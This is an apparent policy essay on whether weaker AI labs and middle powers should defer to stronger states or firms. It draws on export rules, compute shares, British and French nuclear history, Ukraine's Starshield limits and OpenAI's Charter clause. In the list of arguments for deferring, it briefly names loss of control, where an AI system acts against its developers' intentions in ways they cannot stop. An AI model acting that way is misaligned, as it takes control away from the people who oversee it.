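# Whether a weaker AI developer should defer to a stronger state or lab or keep independent capacity

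## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models. Most other countries and AI companies depend on those firms or their governments for models, chips, money or military protection. A weaker developer is a lab or national programme that cannot match the best systems with its own resources. It must decide how far to defer to the stronger partner it relies on and how much independent capacity to keep. Deferring means accepting the partner's decisions on what to build, how to use it or whether to compete. Independent capacity is the ability to build, run or assess AI systems that no outside party can switch off.

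A lab can face this choice with a bigger company, which may offer it money, data centres or a merger, or with its own government, which may buy its models, restrict where it sells them or tell it what they must be able to do. The French developer Mistral still trains its own models, but *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes its growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's financing and customers. Even the strongest labs depend on other companies for computing power. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI's inputs.

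A middle power is a state with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China. Its stronger partner is one of those two countries and the firms under that country's laws. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the French president, Emmanuel Macron: "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, worries more about countries going without the best systems. In his foreword to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues at his institute, he counts failure to use those systems among the greatest threats to sovereignty and calls the instinct to build everything at home understandable but wrong. The two papers agree that no country can supply all its own AI, but they differ over how much dependence is safe.

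### What a weaker developer can give up

Deference can cover the right to compete, control over use, or control over supply.

The right to compete is the freedom to build a rival system, alone or with others. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. Under the draft, recipients cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that the draft does not name China and that its wording is broad enough to cover a joint project of American allies. Reuters could not determine whether the letter would be sent.

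Control over use means deciding what a system does and for whom. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule on rented computing power that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the field's unit of computing power. A data-centre owner in Malaysia may therefore have paid for all its chips and still not be free to choose its customers.

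Control over supply is the assurance that models, chips and cloud services will keep coming. The same rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The US government can therefore hold up a Brazilian company's order even if the company has no Chinese customers.

A developer can give up one of these and keep the others. Japan's Noetra project is building its own models for robots and factories, so it has kept the right to compete, but it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors that remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Similarly, Anthropic rents computing power from Google and sells models that compete with Google's. Conversely, a ministry can give up building models and download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can copy and run without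 the developer's permission. If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, it decides what the model does, and nobody can withdraw it.

Supply affects the other two, because a partner that can stop shipments can enforce conditions on use or on competing that it otherwise could not.

### Four pathways between deference and independence

Varela Sandoval and colleagues identify four pathways that fall between full deference and full independence. Their institute, the London think tank Chatham House, published the paper on 16 February 2026 and updated it on 13 March.

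Specialising means becoming hard to replace in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands leverage. Chatham House advises governments to pick one or two such niches and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers in them. Using this leverage can weaken it. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers.

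A state aligns when it commits to one superpower's technology in return for access, security and lower costs. The paper's example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up the hope of full technological independence in return for American models and data centres. An aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities shift, and it loses access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. The paper recommends that the junior partner put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending them, and keep enough engineers to evaluate the technology it receives.

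Sharing means pooling money and computing power with other middle powers and bargaining together. The European Union has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, joint research funds and a common AI law, but its members still depend overwhelmingly on American firms for cloud services and frontier models. Sharing appeals mostly as a defense, because a bloc is harder to isolate or coerce than any one member. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries or the Gulf states, may find it easier to agree.

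Hedging means relying on several suppliers while building some capacity of one's own. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and invests in Japanese-language models for government work. Hedging requires skilled staff to make American, European and Chinese parts work together, and it can make all three suppliers suspicious. Chatham House thinks it suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which can handle these difficulties and face no immediate threat to their existence. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls middle powers with influence between the two camps "technological swing states" and complains that research on the rivalry mostly overlooks them.

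The pathways overlap, so they can't be ranked neatly by independence. Aligning is closest to full deference, but a state can align and specialise at the same time. Japan, the paper's model example of hedging, also makes chip materials and equipment that American industry needs.

### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best publicly available model on 3 December 2026, by the measure Raschka (2026) used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to compare releases over time. In November, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reported that the model ranked third on the main index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared leading models on capability and cost in July, and the ones it singled out came from American and Chinese companies. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's broader list of notable models, counts 59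 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

Computing capacity is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. In January, Song and colleagues used an older split of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for the rest.

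Countries' shares of AI compute differ depending on whether it is counted by owner or by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Chinese developers can use more than Chinese companies own because they also rent machines abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates make up roughly a fifth of China's supply. The United States also depends on foreign supply, since one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

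The best open-weight models trail proprietary ones by months. For each leading open model, Raschka found the day a proprietary model first reached the same score. By that method, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for January to May 2026, but six to seven months for cyber skills in October.

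A government that downloads one of these models still needs somewhere to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier release in the same series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, lists a setup with 64 or more AI chips for serving it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that the best open model able to fit on a single server scored ten points below the top, so a country short of chips is further behind in practice than the four months in the headline.

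The frontier gap, which researchers at the Carnegie Endowment call the "frontier premium", is the difference in usefulness between the best models and the best cheap or open alternatives. A lag in days does not measure this loss in usefulness to someone who chooses an open model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes two possible outcomes. If frontier models pull further ahead, American technology could become central to the world economy and give Washington great leverage. If open models keep up, many countries have less at stake in the race and more suppliers to choose from.

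### Terms from alliances and bargaining

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, who studied military alliances, described two fears that every ally has. The first is abandonment, or being left without help. For example, an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users, including customers in allied countries. The second is entrapment, or being drawn into a partner's conflicts or policies. Kazakhstan, for example, has signed up to both Pax Silica and a Chinese-launched AI organisation, and the draft State Department letter would make it choose between them. Snyder saw that guarding against one danger tends to increase the other. An ally that binds itself more tightly to its partner, so that the partner will not leave, has less chance of staying out of the partner's conflicts.

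An outside option is what a party can fall back on if a deal fails, and it determines how much that party must concede. A ministry that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines can refuse terms that a ministry with no substitute would have to accept.

Economists call it a hold-up problem when a partner can raise its price once the other side depends on it. A cloud company might win a hospital's business with a low price, then charge more after the hospital has moved its records and trained its staff on the company's software. Suppose, for illustration, that access to the best model is worth 100 a year to a government, and the best substitute is worth 70. The supplier can charge up to 30 before the government does better by leaving. If, after some years of use, switching would cost the government 40, the substitute is worth only 30 in the year of the switch. The supplier can then charge up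 to 70, although its model is no better than before. Instead of money, it could demand a vote, a trade concession or a promise not to build a competitor.

Brookings expects switching costs to rise as foreign systems move from offices into factories and infrastructure, because data pile up in proprietary formats, workers learn one platform, and governments hesitate to disrupt services. This supports Chatham House's advice that an aligning state should use its land, energy and market to win concessions when it aligns, while it can still walk away.

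A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state would have this advantage if its AI could disable all other countries' weapons and networks before anyone could respond. The possibility that one side could gain such a lead changes the bargaining, because a partner with this advantage could break its promises without fear of punishment, and the weaker side's outside option would be worth very little.

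### The main arguments on each side

For deferring:

- Frontier AI costs more than most countries or labs can raise. Brookings cites expected capital spending of more than $700 billion by five American companies in 2026 alone, much of it on AI.
- A partner's systems are ready now, whereas Noetra does not plan to have its main robotics model until around 2030.
- Countries that cannot use the best models will be less able to defend themselves, grow or run public services, as Song and colleagues warn.
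- Fewer racers means less pressure to rush. A developer with rivals close behind may skimp on safety work and so raise the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop.
- A strong partner can protect a weak one against third parties. Pax Silica, for instance, may help its members withstand Chinese pressure on their supplies.

For independence:

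- A supplier or its government can cut off access, and a country with no substitute then loses whatever it has built on top.
- Even a second-best system improves the outside option, and with it the terms of the next deal.
- Owning a system means deciding what it does and whose law applies. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, which Chatham House reports as a growing worry even among allies.
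- Outsiders with the skill and computing power to test models themselves may catch dangers that a leading lab misses or would rather not publish.
- With several capable developers in the world, it is harder for one company or government to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

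## Military reliance on an ally in Britain, France and Ukraine

America's allies faced this choice over nuclear weapons decades before they faced it over AI. Britain eventually bought its missiles from the United States but kept the decision to fire them. France paid to build its own. Ukraine has fought Russia's full-scale invasion since 2022 with American satellites and intelligence and its own drones. In all three countries, much has depended on how long they could carry on if the United States refused to help.

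### Britain's bomb, from Quebec to Nassau

British scientists led the field in 1941, when a government committee concluded that a uranium bomb would work. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, but the British government hesitated. By the next summer the Americans were pulling ahead. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and urged him to merge the two projects while Britain still had something to offer.

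Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to merge their countries' atomic bomb projects on 19 August 1943, in the secret Quebec Agreement. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against anybody else without the other's consent, and not to tell outsiders about it. Britain also let the United States veto its commercial and industrial uses of nuclear energy after the war. The agreement gave Britain, the weaker partner, a formal say over the bomb's use, and in July 1945 British representatives formally consented to the atomic bombing of Japan.

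The arrangement ended soon after the two leaders left office. Roosevelt died in April 1945, voters removed Churchill in July, and Congress had never seen the agreement. The McMahon Act, which President Harry Truman signed in August 1946, made it illegal to share atomic secrets with any foreign country. In January 1948 Britain also gave up its right of consent over American use of atomic weapons, in exchange for limited technical information.

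By then Clement Attlee's government was building a bomb alone. The cabinet sub-committee that made the decision on 8 January 1947 feared that the United States would retreat into isolation and that Britain would cease to be a great power. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues a few months earlier that he wanted a bomb with "a bloody Union Jack on top of it".

Britain tested an atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952 and became the third nuclear power. It had hoped the test would persuade the United States to share nuclear information again, but it did not. Within a month the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb, which put Britain several years behind again. Britain was also slow to produce atomic bombs and had only ten in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, so the Royal Air Force arranged to carry American ones. American officers kept custody of those bombs, and Britain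 could not use them without American agreement.

Sharing resumed only after Britain tested its own thermonuclear design in November 1957. In 1958, Congress changed the law to let the US government share weapons secrets with allies that had already made "substantial progress", and only Britain qualified. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called "the Great Prize", on 3 July 1958.

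Britain got the partnership back by showing that it could manage without it, and supporters of independent capacity can fairly cite this as a success. But the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957 also helped. Three weeks later, President Dwight Eisenhower promised Macmillan that he would ask Congress to relax the McMahon Act. The successful British test came two weeks after that promise. Britain's weapons work explains why it qualified for an exception, but the US government, frightened by Sputnik, was already looking to make one before the test.

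The next crisis also came from Britain's reliance on the United States. Britain cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch. In return it let American submarines use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration, which had other missiles, decided that it no longer needed Skybolt and cancelled it. Britain had already given up Blue Streak, which might have replaced it.

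Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December and got a better weapon, the submarine-launched Polaris missile. Submarines are much harder to find than bombers on an airfield. Britain would assign the submarines to NATO, except when it judged that its "supreme national interests" were at stake. The two governments signed the sales agreement in April 1963. Britain had almost no alternative at Nassau, but it still did well because Kennedy did not want to bring down a friendly government or lose a loyal ally. This counts in favour of deferring, but it also means that the British deterrent survived because of one president's goodwill over a few days.

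### What Britain controls today

Trident replaced Polaris in the 1990s. Britain builds the submarines and warheads but draws the missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. In *Nuclear Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Pollard (2024) describes the force as "completely operationally independent" because only the prime minister can authorise its use. He adds that buying the missiles from the United States makes the deterrent much cheaper.

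The Trident missiles on British submarines have no American lock, according to UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent*. A submarine that has left its base at Faslane can stay hidden for months and fire without outside help.

Britain relies on the United States to build and maintain its missiles, as Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) points out. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *british nuclear weapons*, goes further and argues that Britain has dismantled the industry it would need to design warheads, enrich uranium or build missiles alone. It lists British dependencies on the United States ranging from targeting software to tritium, a gas that warheads need and that must be replaced as it decays. The Foreign Policy Centre's *The Future of Britain's WMD*, a report on what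 should follow Trident, calls the independence of the British weapon a "false premise".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different lengths of time. A prime minister could fire immediately, even if Washington objected. UK Defence Journal estimates that if American support ended, the force would take several years, and perhaps more than a decade, to degrade seriously, because Britain has stockpiles, spare parts and trained staff. Nobody has tested that estimate. Even if the true figure is half as long, a British government would have time to negotiate, find another supplier or wait for the next American president.

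### France and the case for a second centre of decision

Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, believed that no country could leave its survival to another's judgement. An American president who used nuclear weapons to defend Europe would risk a Soviet strike on American cities, and in 1961 de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris. American pressure had also forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain concluded that it must never again fall out with Washington, while French leaders decided they needed weapons that Washington could not restrain.

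France tested its first bomb in February 1960. After the Nassau agreement, Kennedy offered Polaris to France as well. De Gaulle refused at a press conference in January 1963, because France did not yet have submarines to carry the missiles or warheads to fit them, and because he would not place French nuclear forces under American-led command. At the same press conference he vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community, partly because he thought Britain was too closely tied to the United States.

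Independence was expensive. At its peak in the late 1960s the nuclear force took about half of what France spent on military equipment, at the expense of its conventional forces. France's military budget law for 2024 to 2030 gives the deterrent about 13 per cent of all planned defence spending. (This is a share of a larger total, so the fall is less steep than it looks.)

France also depended partly on American suppliers. In the mid-1960s the US government refused to license the export of its most powerful computers to the French nuclear weapons programme. De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with Plan Calcul, to create a French computer industry, but the industry never caught up with IBM. France took more than eight years to go from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while Britain took about five. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in *The Covert French Connection*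 (1989) that American officials had secretly helped the French with warheads and missiles from the early 1970s, often by listening to their plans and hinting at which were on the wrong track. As with Britain, the help came after France had shown that it would go ahead without it.

The French argued that such a small force could deter the Soviet Union without being able to win a war, because it only had to destroy more than France was worth to an attacker. British officials added an argument that applied to the whole alliance. If London or Paris could also decide to retaliate, Moscow would have to judge each government's nerve correctly, not just Washington's.

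A made-up example shows how this works and where it can fail. Suppose Soviet leaders see a 60 per cent chance that Washington would retaliate for an attack on West Germany, and a 30 per cent chance that Paris would. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that neither retaliates is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent, so the attacker faces a 72 per cent risk of retaliation instead of 60. But suppose Washington becomes less willing to risk its cities because Europeans have their own bombs, and the chance that it would retaliate drops to 40 per cent. The combined risk is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58 per cent, and the alliance is slightly worse off than with no French force.

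Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, set out the American objection to small independent nuclear forces in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 16 June 1962, calling them "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". The United States was then planning to strike military targets first and spare Soviet cities, in the hope that Moscow would spare Western ones. That plan required a single commander, because a small force could threaten little except cities, and an ally that fired early would wreck the plan. The Soviet Union might also be tempted to destroy an ally's few bombers on the ground.

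The French replied that a controlled nuclear war would still be fought over Europe, so Europeans had more interest than Americans in preventing it. McNamara also weakened his own case a week later by explaining that he objected only to forces Washington could not coordinate, which excluded Britain's because its bombers worked to a joint plan with the American ones. He had a point about obsolescence, since France's first bombers were vulnerable. From 1971 France put missiles on submarines. In 1974 the NATO allies, including the United States, declared at Ottawa that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance's deterrence. Nobody can know whether they did, because the attack they were meant to deter never came.

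### Ukraine and the partner's off switch

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and they lost their connection and washed ashore. The Ukrainians had wrongly believed that Starlink's service extended to Crimea. When they asked Musk to activate it there, he refused because he feared that the attack would start a much bigger war. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first reported that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast, but Isaacson corrected the account after Musk said there had been no coverage to switch off. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives the corrected account and adds that Ukraine had no standing to compel Musk.

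The correction suggests that Musk did not break a commitment, but the outcome for the drones was the same either way. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual shutdown elsewhere in the same month as the drone incident, in parts of southern Ukraine that Ukrainian troops were retaking. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

The United States suspended military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, three days after President Donald Trump quarrelled with President Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office. On 5 March American officials confirmed that they had also paused intelligence sharing. Two days later the satellite company Maxar said that Washington had suspended Ukrainian accounts in the US government programme that supplied Ukraine with satellite images. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, after which military aid and intelligence sharing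 resumed. *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) describes the pause as a way to force Ukraine to the negotiating table, and judged by that aim it worked in about a week.

During that week Ukraine had less warning of Russian attacks and more trouble finding targets for its long-range Western weapons. Russian troops also retook most of the ground Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They had been shelling the only good supply road there for weeks, so the pause probably hastened a Ukrainian retreat that was already likely.

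The October 2026 dispute was less clear-cut. Washington wanted Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries because Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices before the midterm elections. His envoys complained about them at a meeting in Miami on 9 October. Within days, Ukraine's terminals for Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, stopped working on fast-moving drones. By 15 October they worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 km/h. In a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), two American officials and one Western official traced the order to the White House. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not say whether someone else there had.

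Lastovyria reports that in the same fortnight Ukraine received no early warning of ballistic missiles on 13–14 October or on 19 October, and that people in Kyiv woke to explosions before the sirens sounded. *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials believed the United States had stopped sharing some key intelligence. Washington denied this and blamed weather and technical faults. A Ukrainian aviation expert told Lastovyria that several highly reliable systems were very unlikely to fail at once by accident. This is a reason to doubt the official explanation, but it does not show who ordered what.

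On 23 October, Ukrainian defence officials contradicted Trump's claim that the Starlink restrictions were over, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims, defence officials say* (2026). By early December, according to Fakti.bg's *Zelensky*, service was back to normal over territory that Kyiv controls, but the speed limit still applied along the whole front line and over occupied land. Ukraine's foreign minister said on 2 December that American intelligence was arriving without delay, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*.

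Associated Press' *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine's Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026) explains that interceptor drones lose contact with their operators above Starshield's 160 km/h limit and so cannot catch the Shahed drones that Russia sends against power stations. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations* cites the Institute for the Study of War, which heard from two sources in the Ukrainian military leadership that units were losing more drones and cancelling missions. However, the newsletter that published Lastovyria reported that Ukraine's interception rate fell only minimally during the slowdown. The damage so far looks serious for particular operations but well short of a collapse.

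Gupta had described this sort of pressure in June 2026, four months before it happened. She thought a "soft kill switch" was more insidious than an open cut-off. A supplier could slow an AI service down, make it slightly less accurate or offer an older version, and then deny that anything had changed. Ukraine's trouble with Starshield shows how hard such a limit is to contest, because a country that can't establish who imposed it doesn't know whom to bargain with. Musk says that the US government controls the system. Zelensky suspected SpaceX in November, although Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had earlier assured him that the government had more control.

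### What Ukraine can offer or withhold

Ukraine gave way within about a week in March 2025, but in October 2026 it kept hitting refineries. On 1 November Zelensky offered to stop the strikes for a month if the United States sent interceptor missiles for Ukraine's Patriot air defences. The military commentator Korshak (2026), in his newsletter *Nov. 6 2026, Day 1,717*, doubts that the offer was serious, since he thinks the Americans had no missiles to spare. He still finds it historic because Ukraine was proposing terms over something it fully controlled. The drones are Ukrainian, so Washington could ask Kyiv to ground them but could not ground them itself. Other circumstances had also changed since 2025, as Ukraine was by then gaining more ground than it lost and the earlier pause had given it a reason to prepare.

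Ukraine also has battlefield data that AI developers want. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of battlefield video from drone crews, which developers can use to train AI to recognise targets and judge tactics. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who has led much of this work, calls such data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations. Data give Ukraine less leverage than drones, because a partner that has already copied them has less reason to keep paying. Ukraine can limit this problem by letting allies train models on Ukrainian servers, and new footage keeps some of its value because the war is changing.

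Finding other suppliers only partly reduces Ukraine's reliance on American intelligence, and those suppliers can set their own conditions. Italy plans to give Ukraine images from two advanced radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night. Aktuálně.cz's *Náhrada za USA?* reports that the satellites can image a chosen area about every 36 hours and cannot fully replace the volume of American intelligence. Italy also reportedly insists that Ukraine use them only to watch Ukrainian territory.

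### Planet Labs and the loss of outside checking

The American company Planet Labs sells satellite pictures to newspapers, aid agencies and governments. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, it began delaying the release of pictures of the region by 14 days. In early April it began withholding them indefinitely, with exceptions made case by case. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the restricted area covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Planet called its decision voluntary and said the US government had asked for it. Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reports that the government had asked every imagery provider to do the same.

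Officials feared that Iran was choosing targets from commercial satellite pictures. Planet's concern for American troops was reasonable, but the restriction also removed a check on the American government. Early in the war, the company's pictures had helped to establish how badly a strike had damaged an Iranian school. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, said in Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the decision seemed to have less effect on the battlefield than on what the American public could understand.

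Later events give her some support. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises an article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. It quotes a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, who said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. Adversaries could buy those images, while journalists and aid groups had none. According to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting, Planet restored access to images of nearly 800 Iranian sites by early July, but Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza stayed restricted. Access was still partial in late November.

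No law forced Planet to comply, but Militarnyi notes that the US government is the largest customer of these companies, which gives them a reason to grant its requests. The restriction affected a newspaper in an allied country that had done nothing to provoke it and had nobody to appeal to. Evaluators who test AI models through a developer's service are similarly exposed, because whoever controls their access can end their work.

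### Control over use, control over supply, and time

Britain has full control over the use of Trident but little over its supply. India's position with its French-built Rafale fighters is weaker. India can fly them wherever it likes, but Gupta explains that France withheld the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission to make any substantive change, including fitting its own weapons. Ukraine controls neither the use nor the supply of Starshield, and it had no formal way to prevent the speed limit.

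How soon a withdrawal does harm varies even more. Missiles already in a submarine keep working after deliveries stop, but a supplier can change a satellite connection at any moment. Most AI is like the satellite connection, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. A downloaded open-weight model is closer to the missile. Being able to keep operating for a while after a withdrawal is therefore a cheaper goal than full independence, and it has been valuable to Britain. A weaker developer could pursue it with spare chips, downloaded models and engineers who have practised switching.

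### How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests the Quebec Agreement on nuclear weapons as a model for a pact among democracies. Under the pact, they would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within his proposed government project. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain little lasting protection. It was secret and depended on two leaders, and an American law overrode it within three years. A treaty that Congress had approved would have been harder to disregard.

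Nuclear deterrence applies less well to AI. Russia has roughly twenty times as many nuclear warheads as Britain, but the extra warheads do nothing to prevent a single British submarine from doing it unbearable damage. When AI systems compete directly, such as when one side's model looks for software flaws and the other side's looks for them in order to repair them, the better model has the advantage. The lag of open models in cyber skills therefore matters a great deal. France largely answered McNamara's complaint about obsolescence with submarines, but that complaint is harder to answer for AI.

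Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, and that advanced AI might locate hidden nuclear submarines. If he is right, a second-best model offers little protection, and a nuclear deterrent loses much of its value too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. A country would not need a leading model to make that threat. But it would be an odd threat for a middle power to make against the ally that protects it, so it offers little help to a country worried about its own ally.

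Most uses of AI are not contests of this kind. A tax office or a hospital needs a model that does the job, and it loses little if its counterpart in a rival country has a better one. For these uses, a second-best model that nobody can withdraw is worth having, much as a small nuclear force is.

The difference in lifespan is harder to overcome. Polaris served Britain from 1968 to 1996, so Britain needed a new missile from Washington only about once a generation. A leading AI model loses its lead within months, so a weaker developer that relies on a partner to stay near the frontier has to renew the arrangement several times a year. Each renewal gives the partner another chance to change the terms. Britain has a cushion of several years because a missile from the 1990s can still do what Britain needs. A downloaded model also keeps working, but its owner can't rely on it for long in a contest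 with newer ones.

The argument for a second centre of decision may apply to AI better than the argument for a small arsenal does, if the second centre tests models instead of building rivals to them. Suppose a leading lab catches 80 per cent of the dangerous faults in its models, and an outside team catches half of those the lab misses. Together they catch 90 per cent. The outside team can do this without a model as good as the lab's, but it needs different methods, because a team that repeats the lab's tests will miss the same faults. It also needs access that the lab cannot withdraw when the results are unwelcome.

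## OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project

Britain and France had to decide how far to rely on an ally that was already ahead of them. OpenAI tried to settle a similar question in advance. In April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit, it published a Charter promising to stop competing to build the most powerful AI if a safer rival came close to building it first. OpenAI has never acted on the promise, and it omitted the promise from a new statement of its principles in April 2026.

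### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company worried that a race in the last stage of development would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

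OpenAI defined neither "safety-conscious" nor "value-aligned." A safety-conscious lab might be one that publishes safety research, or one that has delayed a profitable product. "Value-aligned" could mean that the lab shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting everyone, or that its AI reliably does what people want. OpenAI also didn't say who would judge whether a lab met these criteria, so its own leaders would have to decide whether their closest competitor qualified for their help.

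The trigger has a similar problem, because somebody has to estimate the probability. Suppose Anthropic had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 55 per cent chance. Anthropic would pass the two-year test, but OpenAI might still build AGI first, and its leaders could reasonably say that they did not have to stop yet.

"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety techniques to a full merger. A lab could rejoin the race a month after lending ten researchers, but not after handing over its data centres. The Charter also does not specify what OpenAI would receive in return, such as board seats, profits or use of the finished system. Under OpenAI's typical trigger, talks would start when the rival was probably within two years of finishing. By then, OpenAI's help might be losing value, as Britain's atomic research was in 1942.

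Under the Charter, OpenAI could stand aside without failing in its mission, because it considers that mission fulfilled if its work helps others build AGI that benefits everyone. But OpenAI also wrote that it must stay at the cutting edge, since advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. These two commitments become harder to reconcile if another project takes the lead.

### The clause from 2019 to 2026

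Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI complicated the promise. *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker. They report that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and that Altman agreed to keep the clause. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anybody. Altman at first denied that the provision existed, they report, though he says he does not remember this. If Amodei is right, OpenAI could still have lent staff to a rival after 2019, but it needed Microsoft's consent to merge with one. Amodei left in 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and Anthropic is now an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help.

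The clause still had some formal force. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm placed the Charter's principles above any duty to make a profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business, and the proposal did not mention the Charter.

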